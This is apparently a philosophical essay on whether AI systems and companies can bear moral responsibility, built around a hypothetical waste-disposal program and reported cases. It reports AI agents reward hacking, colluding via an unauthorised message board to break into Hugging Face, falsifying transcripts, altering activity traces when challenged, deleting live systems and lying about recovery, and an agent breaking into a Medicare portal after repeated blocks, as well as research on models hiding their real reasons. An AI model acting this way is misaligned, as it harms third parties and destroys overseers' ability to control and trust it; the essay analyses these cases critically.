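On this view, only agents can take away someone's autonomy. Mele imagines a case in which an electrical field, rather than a team of brainwashers, changes Beth's values. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then still be autonomous. This is hard to believe, because the field, like the brainwashers, would have removed values she had spent years refining.

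### Whether designers fix the aims

All these versions of the argument assume that designers settle what a system aims at. An engineer who writes "choose the cheapest disposal method" into a program does settle it. But developers of current AI systems rarely write aims this way. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, let it act, score what it does, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After many rounds, the network behaves as if it had aims, although nobody wrote them or can reliably read them off the numbers.

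The aim that training produces may differ from the one the developers intended. Suppose they train the waste program in a simulator and reward it for keeping costs and the level in the tank low. A program that aimed at safe, cheap disposal would score well, but so would one that aimed only at a low reading on the tank's gauge. If the simulated factory has no storm drain, the two will get the same scores, and the developers may not discover which one they have until it opens the valve. The reward function is a formula that developers use in training, and the trained system may pursue something else that happened to go with high scores. Hakli and Mäkelä instead treat the function as something the robot wants.

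Some AI systems have departed from the aims their developers gave them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one attempt at making a piece of code run faster, OpenAI's model o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

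This doesn't show that either model had aims of its own in the sense that concerns Mele. A model that oversteps its authority may be pursuing the goal it was given, by means that nobody effectively ruled out. Or it may have picked up a goal in training that nobody chose. Either way, the developers didn't determine its conduct as Diana determined Ernie's. This also counts against Courtenage's claim that a design must give its makers assurance that the system will do what they want. If the report about GPT-6.1 Astra is right, OpenAI designed and trained the system, then shelved it because the company lacked that assurance.

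Hakli and Mäkelä say that compelled desires needn't come from an agent, so they can reply that an aim that arose by accident in training is still one the system didn't arrange and perhaps can't get rid of. But the comparison with Beth was persuasive largely because someone had secretly remade her for his own purposes. Without the dean, the system just has basic aims it never chose, as human beings do. Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to show that people can get rid of their basic aims in some way that no designed system could.

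One of Gudmunsen's reasons for thinking that designers are the source of what their products do is that they would have changed the design to get the same result in other conditions. Someone designing a golf ball for the moon, for example, would make it heavier to allow for the weaker gravity. This is true of the results that designers want. But if slightly different training had kept GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope, OpenAI would hardly have changed the training to make it overstep. The overstepping therefore depended less reliably on the developers' choices than the intended behaviour did. So on this criterion, the excuse from design is weakest for the behaviour that people are most likely to complain about. That doesn't make the model responsible, since it may lack other things that responsibility requires.

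### Aims that are closed to reasons

The design argument is about moral agents, so it doesn't directly threaten non-agential responsibility. Manipulation excuses Beth because it takes away her control over her own values. If a system's responsibility doesn't depend on that kind of control, lacking it doesn't excuse the system. Radtke's conditions, for example, include nothing about where a system's aims came from. Even if the bank's founders made growth its goal, the bank planned its mortgage business, and people can ask it why.

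On Dempsey's account, having been made by moral agents is part of what makes something a morally significant system. Hakli and Mäkelä treat much the same fact as an excuse. Both views could be right, because Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether a robot is an autonomous moral agent, and Dempsey grants from the start that his systems are not.

But a defender of non-agential responsibility must still require some kind of control, or hurricanes would be responsible too. Being conversable already involves being able to change course for a good reason. The company with the unchangeable charter can't do this about waste. Its directors can read the villagers' letter and agree with every word, and the company will still choose the cheapest method. The same is true of a waste program whose engineers have locked its priorities. Neither system is answerable for its aim, because no reason can change it, and this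 would be just as true if an accident in training had fixed the aim instead of a designer.

A system that can change its aim in response to reasons has a poor excuse in saying that a designer gave it that aim. When the first villager complains, the ordinary paint company might say that its founders set it up to keep costs down. That excuse won't work with the second villager, because by then the company has had the chance to reconsider the aim and has kept it. The same would be true of a program that could take in the complaint and change its priorities.

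This is enough for answerability, which depends on whether a system can respond to reasons now. It isn't enough for Dempsey, who wants companies to deserve blame the way people do. In people, manipulation seems to take away desert, and few of us would give Beth much credit for her new capacity for work. Dempsey would have to explain why a founder's control over a company's aims doesn't affect what the company deserves. He could say that the founder, unlike the dean, didn't replace any earlier values. But Diana and the devil didn't replace any either, and many people would still excuse the agents they made.

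## How far present AI systems meet the conditions

The waste program is hypothetical, and its aims and abilities were chosen to suit the argument. Among real systems in 2026, it most resembles language-model agents. A language model is a trained network that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that some of its output runs as commands on a computer, and by feeding the results back to it until it finishes the task. A paint company could put such an agent in charge of its waste.

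*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides writers on AI moral agency into two camps. Accommodating writers think a system with complex enough organisation could have the necessary capacities. Sceptics reply that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Both camps assume the question is whether the system has the properties that make something an agent. A third option is to weaken the conditions for agency and attach less significance to it.

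### Agents that are accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, take this option and call the result "mind-less morality". They define an agent as anything that can change its state in response to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something qualifies depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to record. They define morality as a threshold on those features. Suppose an inspector records how many litres of solvent the waste program sends into the storm drain each day, and sets the threshold at zero. The program is morally good if the figure is zero every day, and evil otherwise.

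Floridi and Sanders consider such agents accountable but not morally responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains this with their comparison to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life and another dog can damage a sofa, and people correct or punish dogs without thinking them morally responsible. Engineers can likewise modify or delete software that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders see separating accountability from responsibility as an advantage, because people then don't have to find a human to blame in every case.

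Floridi and Sanders call some systems agents without holding them responsible, while Dempsey and Radtke think a system can be responsible without being an agent. If the waste program opens the valve, Floridi and Sanders would have somebody repair the program or switch it off. Radtke's view implies that a program that met his conditions would also owe the villagers an explanation. The word "accountable" is also confusing, because Shoemaker thinks accountability requires feeling for other people's interests, while Floridi and Sanders consider a dog accountable.

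Floridi and Sanders's view also makes moral agency depend on the observer's level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses these levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. A user may see a system that rewrites its own rules, while a designer who can read the code sees one fixed program doing the rewriting. At the designer's level the system doesn't change its rules, so by Floridi and Sanders's definition it isn't an agent at that level. They accept that agency is relative in this way. But it would be odd if whether the waste program did wrong depended on how closely an engineer had studied it.

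### List's parallel and Erskine's objection

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List asks the more usual question of whether machines could meet the conditions for responsibility. He notes that firms and AI systems are both goal-directed agents that aren't human. If a firm can be responsible without being conscious, because it can make moral judgements and act on them, then an artificial system that could do the same would be responsible too. List tentatively defends this as a possibility. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if someone has arranged to take on the liability.

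How much List's proposal requires of engineers depends on what "function as a moral agent" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Moor's scale of ethical agents. Moor calls a cash machine that keeps out thieves an implicit ethical agent, because its makers' values are built into it. An explicit ethical agent works out what would be right from an ethical model. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, much as people can. A waste program with a rule against opening one valve would be at the bottom of the scale, and its rule wouldn't stop the solvent from escaping through a different valve. List's proposal makes sense only for systems higher on the scale.

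Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, tests language models against List and Pettit's conditions for agency and for responsibility. Models easily meet the conditions for agency. A model's representations are the numbers it learned in training and the temporary values it computes from the current text. Its motivations come from the user's instructions and from later training meant to shape its conduct, and it acts by producing text. One could also argue that a model choosing between two replies faces a morally significant choice and can judge which reply is better. Dai doubts that it has the required control, because being able to represent a moral judgement doesn't ensure being able to act on it. She mentions a report that GPT-4 scored at the level of a typical graduate student on a test of moral development. The test asked what a person in an imaginary dilemma should do, so a high score doesn't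 show what the model itself would do in such a situation.

Firms contain people and AI systems do not, which weakens the parallel between them. Courtenage (2023) uses this difference to develop the design argument in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*.

Erskine, a scholar of international relations, accepts much of the parallel but thinks today's machines are not moral agents. In *AI and the future of IR* (2024) she argues that the threshold for moral agency must be modest, since human beings meet it despite limited rationality and patchy knowledge. Most states and many companies meet it too, because they can review their conduct and revise their own rules. Machines so far have only what she calls reactive autonomy. Her example is the Phalanx, a naval weapon that can find, track and fire on a target without human help. A moral agent needs reflexive autonomy, which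 is the ability to evaluate and change its aims and to act for its own reasons. For a machine, she says, this means being able to evaluate and revise the code its engineers gave it. She leaves open whether any machine could ever do this.

This criterion suits the Phalanx better than a language model, whose behaviour depends less on code written by engineers than on parameters learned in training. People can reconsider their lives without editing their neurons, so the criterion should instead be whether a system can revise its plans and standards and then act on the revised ones. A language-model agent can drop a plan halfway through a task and write a better one. But its parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so these revisions are lost when the task ends unless something else records them. Erskine's conclusion therefore still fits the standard case, though for a slightly different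 reason from hers.

### A typology with eight places

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, criticises the debate for concentrating on moral agency, which is a very demanding standard. An entity's actions can change people's legal rights and duties even if it lacks the inner motivation that morality is concerned with. He classifies agency by its nature (legal or moral), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations.

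| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that is sued | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A people blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
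| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation blamed for a spill | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that is a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system belongs in the bottom row, but suggests that some might eventually belong in the row above it. The table has no place for Dempsey's companies, because it classifies kinds of agency and Dempsey separates moral responsibility from agency. The table also puts AI systems among individuals, which is natural for a single program at one factory, but many of these systems now work in large groups.

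### Planning and carrying out a course of action

On Radtke's view, none of these authors has yet asked the right question, which is what a system plans and does. Language-model agents do best on this condition. METR measures them by a "50 per cent time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The figure comes mainly from software work, and a human contractor with a 50 per cent success rate would be considered unreliable. Still, a system can't complete two working days' worth of programming without ruling out alternatives and changing course when something fails.

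In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill kept up a plan over several days and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three investigators who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats. noze reports that, in METR's reconstruction, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring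 worked.

This easily meets Bennett's unity condition, because thousands of different actions make sense together only in light of an aim. Keshet would object to the word "plan". In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that a model that writes out several lines of reasoning and picks one still only selects text by statistical rules and doesn't weigh reasons as reasons. He may be right, but the course-of-action view requires only that the plan guide and constrain what happens next, and the bank's plan did that without the bank itself deliberating. So today's agents meet this condition for software tasks that take a person hours, and possibly for much longer ones. There is less evidence about other kinds of work.

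### More than what people did

The next condition is that the course of action doesn't reduce to the acts of individual people. Ordinary uses of AI may well fail this condition. If a manager tells an AI system to find the cheapest contractor and it does, the manager has found the contractor with the help of a tool.

No person seems to have planned the attack at Hugging Face. OpenAI set the test, but the agents were supposed to work alone, and the message board was not part of the design. Fourie observes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in such incidents to the company as a whole or to the developers who set up the tests. OpenAI may still have been careless about the test or the safeguards, which would make it responsible for letting the attack happen, but the attack would still have gone beyond anything a person at OpenAI did.

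Salviato accepted that a company staffed by obedient machines might itself be an agent. The AI agents in this incident don't fit that description very well. About 500 of them took no part in the attack, and at least one stayed out because it judged another agent's actions malicious. Even so, it would be rash to call them free in the way that employees are.

More evidence could change this verdict. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. If a developer had repeatedly rewarded agents for breaking rules to raise their scores, and had known it, the attack would look much more like the developer's own doing. If the tendency had arisen unnoticed, less of the responsibility could be traced back to anyone.

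### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

To be conversable, a system has to answer for itself in words and in conduct. A language model can produce the words, but it is unclear whether the reasons it states have anything to do with what it does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had presumably made the difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 per cent. They also trained a model on questions with a planted clue to which answer would earn the reward.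 The model came to use the clue on nearly every question, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the clue less than 2 per cent of the time.

People do something similar. A shopper may take the last coat on the rail because it was nearest the till, then sincerely say she chose it for its cut. We don't conclude that nobody can reason with her, because her stated reasons match her conduct well enough on most important matters, and we can check her account against what else she does. So a model's failure to mention a hint in a quiz doesn't show that nobody can reason with it either. But a villager who asks the waste program why it opened the valve needs to know whether she can trust its answer on this occasion, and results like these give her little reason for confidence. The models in the experiment date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

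Incidents in 2026 suggest another problem, which is that even an agent's own record isn't reliable evidence of what it did. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined after the attack on Hugging Face were falsified. Fourie recounts a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's model Mythos 5 inventing false identities to get its work approved. When challenged, the model altered the traces of its earlier activity to make them look harmless.

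It may be possible to reason with a dishonest system. Con men can be reasoned with, and people blame them all the more for it. The model evidently registered the challenge and changed its conduct. But as far as anyone can tell, it was responding to the risk of being stopped, much as the bank that scores letters by the chance of a fine responds to the fine. A con man could also have responded to his victim's complaint itself, because he understands it and has at other times done things for other people's sake. Whether the same is true of the model is partly an empirical question. One could test whether it stops when a complaint is justified but carries no threat, and whether it ignores a complaint that carries a threat but is unjustified.

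### Whether a correction lasts

Suppose the program passes that test. The villager shows it that its reason was bad, and it agrees and closes the valve. The next morning the plant starts a new session without any record of the conversation, so the program may open the valve again.

Even within one conversation, a model doesn't always correct an early mistake when it gets new information. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models the same tasks in two ways, with all the details in one message or spread over several. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the details were spread out. The models tended to guess too soon and then rely on the guess even when a later message should have made them drop it. These models were also from 2025, and the later messages contained further details, not objections to the models' answers,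 so the experiment is only indirect evidence about moral correction.

Developers can make a correction last by having the system save notes and read them at the start of each session, or by using the conversation in later training. A system with notes is roughly like a bank where a clerk files a letter and procedures ensure that somebody acts on it. Without notes or later training, a system can agree with everyone who corrects it and never improve.

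Keshet thinks that no such arrangement could be enough. His argument is:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Such agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So they are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

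He compares a model's output with a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. When the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. He supports the fourth step largely by appealing to how models work. They learn to predict the next piece of a text, and in use they draw each piece at random from the likely ones, so the output varies without the model being its author.

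Keshet is right that random variation isn't choice. But his claim that models don't generate and correct their own output during training is out of date for the many current systems that also learn by trial and reward. Describing how text prediction works can't settle the question alone, since a description of neurons firing also leaves out commitments. His argument depends on Searle's view that manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding. A follower of Dennett will reject that view, and further experiments on language models are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

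Radtke can accept Keshet's conclusion about moral agents. If Velasquez is right, companies don't have thoughts that mean something to them either, and their promises bind them because the organisation will keep to what it said. By that standard, a language model alone is conversable only in words, but a system that stores corrections and acts on them could also be conversable in conduct. Researchers could measure how reliably any present system does this, and whether it responds to good reasons more than to mere insistence. Whether that would be enough if nobody in the system understands the reasons is again the dispute about minds. The dispute is sharper here than in the case of the bank, which at least had a clerk who could read the letter.

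### What counts as one system

A villager who wants to complain about an AI system also has to know which of at least four things she is complaining about.

| | Does it act? | Is it there afterwards? | Can it keep a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Only when someone runs it | Until its developer withdraws it | Only through more training |
| One running copy | Yes | Usually not | Until the session ends |
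| The model with its tools, instructions and stored notes | Yes | As long as the operator keeps it | Yes, if it rereads the notes |
| A group of copies | Yes, if they coordinate | Usually not | Only if something keeps the group together |

The trained model lasts, but blaming it means blaming every copy. Suppose forty factories run the same model, and only the paint factory's copy opens a valve. If it did so because of priorities that all forty copies share, it is fair to judge the model by what that copy did, since the others would have done the same in its place. But if it did so because of the paint company's instructions, that judgement would be unfair to the model. The same problem arises with the Hugging Face figures. If agents running on the same model were among both the 700 and the 500, then the model's training doesn't by itself explain which agents joined in.

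The running copy of the AI system performed the act, but like Hanson's extended agencies, it has generally gone by the time anyone complains. A new copy has the same character but wasn't involved in the act, so questioning it is a bit like questioning the twin of the person who acted.

It is hard to hold the whole group of 1,200 responsible for the attack, even though they carried it out together. During the attack, the group had a common aim and a place to discuss it, so it was far better organised than the passengers on Feinberg's train. But it had no rule about which messages represented everyone. On Fleming's account, such a rule is needed to identify the group's own acts. Without one, it is also unclear whether the agents who only read the board belonged to the group. The group also had no arrangement for continuing after the attack, so nothing could later apologise on its behalf.

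Enactivists, who tie agency to the way living things are organised, hold that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings. On their view, a language model doesn't do this, because an observer decides where it begins and ends. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros used conditions of this kind to argue that current language models aren't agents. The argument may well be sound, but by the same standard a company's boundaries are also suspect, because they depend on contracts and registers. People gave companies boundaries by making rules about who acts for them and what they own, and they could do the same for AI systems.

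The best candidate for such rules is the model together with its tools, instructions and notes. At the factory, this system opened the valve, and it will still exist next week to receive the complaint. It can explain itself as well as any of these systems can, but it can't pay for new wells because it owns nothing. Its operator can also replace the model overnight, or delete the notes and start again with the same model. Deleting the notes would remove the record of the spill but leave in place everything that led to it, so by the standard applied to the refounded paint company, this would be the same system. The villager would have to tell it what it had done, but she could reasonably go on blaming it for the wells.

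## What remains for designers, users and the law

A villager can blame the waste program without letting its developers and the paint company off. If two men commit a burglary together, catching one doesn't make the other less guilty. Compensation works differently, because once one burglar has repaid everything they stole, the victim can't claim it again from the other. So if a system could pay compensation, the people involved might owe less, but they could be just as much to blame.

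Sometimes one party's responsibility relieves another of blame. Suppose a shop sends its driver to deliver a sofa, and he deliberately runs down a man he hates. The shop isn't to blame, because it had no reason to distrust him and most adults know not to run people over. To pass the blame to a system in this way, developers would have to show that they were equally entitled to trust it. Saying that the system chose for itself isn't enough, because if they knew it might choose to open a valve, they had a reason to be more careful.

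### Matthias's gap and two replies

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. When an ordinary machine injures someone, a person has often designed, maintained or used it badly. A learning machine's behavior depends partly on what it has learned, which its makers may be unable to predict.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home whose manager, David, has brought in robots that help residents stand up. Physical therapists and specialists in old age helped to develop them, and they adapt to each resident's preferences. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Applied to Tom's injuries, the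 argument for a gap is roughly this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what it might do.
2. Neither David nor the developers had such control or knowledge when the robot pulled.
3. The robot isn't a moral agent, so it isn't responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for Tom's injuries.

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack control and knowledge in this way, but denies that this always excuses them. People who delegate a task to an autonomous system remain responsible for what it does, even if they had no control over it when the harm occurred. They include those who hand over the task on the spot, as David did, and those who designed the system, set its limits and approved it for that purpose.

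Porter uses "attributable" in Scanlon's sense, where an outcome is attributable to people if it gives others a basis for judging them morally. Unlike Shoemaker's notion of attributability, this doesn't require Tom's injuries to express anything about David's character. It also doesn't imply that David is to blame. Porter thinks the people who delegated are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they considered only the likelihood and severity of the harm and ignored moral values, or if their purpose didn't justify the risk. Helping residents to stand and sparing the staff heavy lifting seem good enough purposes, so David is probably responsible but not blameworthy.

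Tom might reasonably ask what use that is to him. Kiener's answer, in *AI and Responsibility*, is that such people owe their victims a response even when they did nothing wrong. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He takes an example from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. Shoemaker says the driver isn't answerable, since the death doesn't reflect any judgement of his, but Kiener says he is, because driving a lorry brings an obligation to guard against accidents.

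He supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. For the driver who killed a child despite taking every precaution, the next best thing is to acknowledge his part, tell the parents what precautions he took and assure them that he meant no disrespect. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

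If an autonomous lorry hits someone, many people are in something like the driver's position. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for weaknesses, compliance officers checked it against the rules, and someone was using the lorry. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsible people, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap.

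Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, not blameworthiness, so his reply can show that somebody owes Tom an answer and still leave Tom with nobody to blame. Having many answers may also help less than it sounds. At the paint factory, the technician could tell the villagers that he followed the checklist, and the clerk that he followed the rule about licences. Both would be telling the truth, but neither could explain, as the company could, why it ran its factory in such a way that their careful work poisoned a river. If companies can have obligations, the company also meets Kiener's condition, since it caused the spill and should have guarded against it.

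### Whether blaming a system shields its makers

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr describes an AI system as a tool built by people with interests, often corporate ones. He argues that the more human we take the tool to be, the easier it is for its creators to dodge responsibility.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it can work without a prompt at every step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant call a being autonomous if it gives itself moral laws. When a company blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour", the phrase seems to explain what happened, and people may stop asking who authorised the system or gave it access to what it destroyed.

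Air Canada tried a defence of this kind. Its chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong advice about bereavement fares, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The argument would have been weak even if a chatbot could be responsible for what it tells people. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to advise customers on its behalf, so on an account like Fleming's, the advice was the airline's own.

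Companies can also shift blame to the person closest to the system. In December 2025 an Amazon engineer used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a defect in a cost-tracking service. Kiro deleted the live system and began to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error", because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani see it as an example of what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person close to the machine absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. They add that no human could have prevented the failure, which seems too strong. The engineer may have had no chance to interrupt Kiro, but somebody could have narrowed the permissions beforehand, or made AI agents follow the rule that two people must approve such changes.

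Experiments also suggest that people don't simply shift blame onto machines. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. Drivers may therefore have more to fear from this tendency than manufacturers, who benefit if people overlook their machines' faults.

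Government offices have a particular reason to worry about shielding. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain in which officials carry out rules they may disagree with and in exchange bear little personal blame, as long as others can trace their decisions up to an elected politician. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to reject claims. The official says the system decided, and her superiors say they never saw the case. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement that lets people avoid responsibility in this way an "ethics sink".

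They deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable, and blame them on the design of the technology and of the office that uses it. Officials who believe AI is bound to be opaque may buy a system that keeps no proper records, making their belief come true. They recommend that offices keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that the people whose work an AI system supports can check that it works properly. They also recommend against using AI where it would make an office less legitimate or less able to look after the public's long-term interests.

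This worry concerns the effects of calling a system responsible, so it doesn't show that a system can't be. People may infer from "the system is to blame" that its makers aren't, even though that inference is usually bad. Altehenger and Menges concede that this risk can outweigh whatever point there is in blaming a machine. People who blame a system can reduce the risk by also naming whoever gave it the task and the means to carry it out.

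Medsker and Virmani also have advice for developers and for the organisations that use their systems. One of their examples is a coding agent made by Replit. In 2025 its user, Jason Lemkin, told it not to touch live data. It wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives anyway, then falsely told him that he couldn't recover the data. Removing the agent's permission to write to the database would have been a much stronger barrier than an instruction. The false answer is also a reason to have separate software record an agent's actions as they happen, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account.

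The person supervising an agent needs to know why it proposes an action and whether anyone could undo it. She also needs time to think and real power to stop the action. If she has none of these, her signature mainly makes her the one who takes the blame.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

A 2026 case from Australia shows how the different views of responsibility apply in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without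 a password, then read parts of internal files, obtained a list of others and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that he had no reason to think it had reached anyone's personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The paint factory's site office was similar but slower, because it read its notices every ten days.

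Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he opened with an apology and told the committee that the company's response was "not good enough". The committee was considering complaints about both the break-in and the delay in reporting it.

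#### Looking for individuals

An individualist would look for the people who made each decision, ask them to explain it, and perhaps penalize them. The computer scientist Toby Walsh partly takes this approach. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, he says that Australia should prosecute OpenAI and that its officers should be held accountable. He thinks they could have prevented the hacks simply by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have made it hard to test an agent on web research, though OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of websites or blocked anything beyond ordinary browsing.

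On Porter's account, the break-in is attributable to the people at OpenAI who designed the agent, approved the test and gave the agent its task. They are blameworthy if the purpose of the test didn't justify the risk to outsiders who had never agreed to it. The risk will be hard to justify if they could have run much the same test more safely. They could be negligent even if they never intended a break-in. METR had reported a year earlier that OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tasks, so the people running the test had some reason to expect an agent to use methods nobody wanted.

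It is harder to blame individuals for the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact the technical people on the other side. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds his other explanation, that the company wanted to know more of the facts first. A conscientious security engineer might well think in both ways. There seems to have been no procedure that made somebody ask whether the Australian government ought to know. If so, an individualist can blame whoever should have set one up, but may find that the delay resulted from many small and fairly reasonable decisions.

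#### The company as an agent and as a system

On Pettit's view, OpenAI is an agent that judged the matter badly, and Australians can blame it much as they would a person. They can demand its reasons, an admission of fault and better conduct. This depends on OpenAI having judgements of its own, which Velasquez would deny.

A defender of non-agential responsibility doesn't need that claim. OpenAI planned and ran the tests, and the harm came from a combination of weak safeguards, late review and slow reporting that no single employee seems to have arranged. The company is also conversable. Kwon heard the committee's criticism and replied that OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even before it fully understood an incident, and that it was monitoring its models' training in real time. A few days before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within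 48 hours. So on this view, whether or not the company has a mind, it owes Australians an explanation and a change in its procedures, and they can hold it to Kwon's promise even if he leaves.

OpenAI may have been responding only to bad publicity, like the bank that scores letters by the chance of a fine. Prompt notice during a scandal is weak evidence of a better motive. The September email is stronger evidence, even though it was late. Kwon agreed with the committee that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it, so the company disclosed something embarrassing that it could probably have kept quiet. But the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under scrutiny, so it is hard to tell how much concern about publicity influenced the disclosure.

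#### The agent that broke in

Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This is a good description from the intentional stance. The agent kept looking for a way round a series of blocks, and nobody had told it to break in. It therefore meets Radtke's condition about planning and carrying out a course of action, and arguably the one about irreducibility.

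But that copy of the agent had presumably finished its run in June, so by September Australians could no longer talk to it, and retraining the model would only repair it. The technology researcher Dana McKay called it "a bit disingenuous" to describe the models as misaligned, because they are programmed to overcome obstacles. That isn't entirely fair, since a developer can want an agent to persist with a difficult search without wanting it to hack a server. But McKay's remark rightly points to the developers, because they decided how persistent the agent would be and how much it could access.

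### What the law can do now

The most likely criminal charge against OpenAI would be unauthorised access to restricted data. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that AI agents are a poor fit for such offences. An agent isn't a legal person, so in law it can't intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person had the necessary intention or knowledge, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't begun an investigation.

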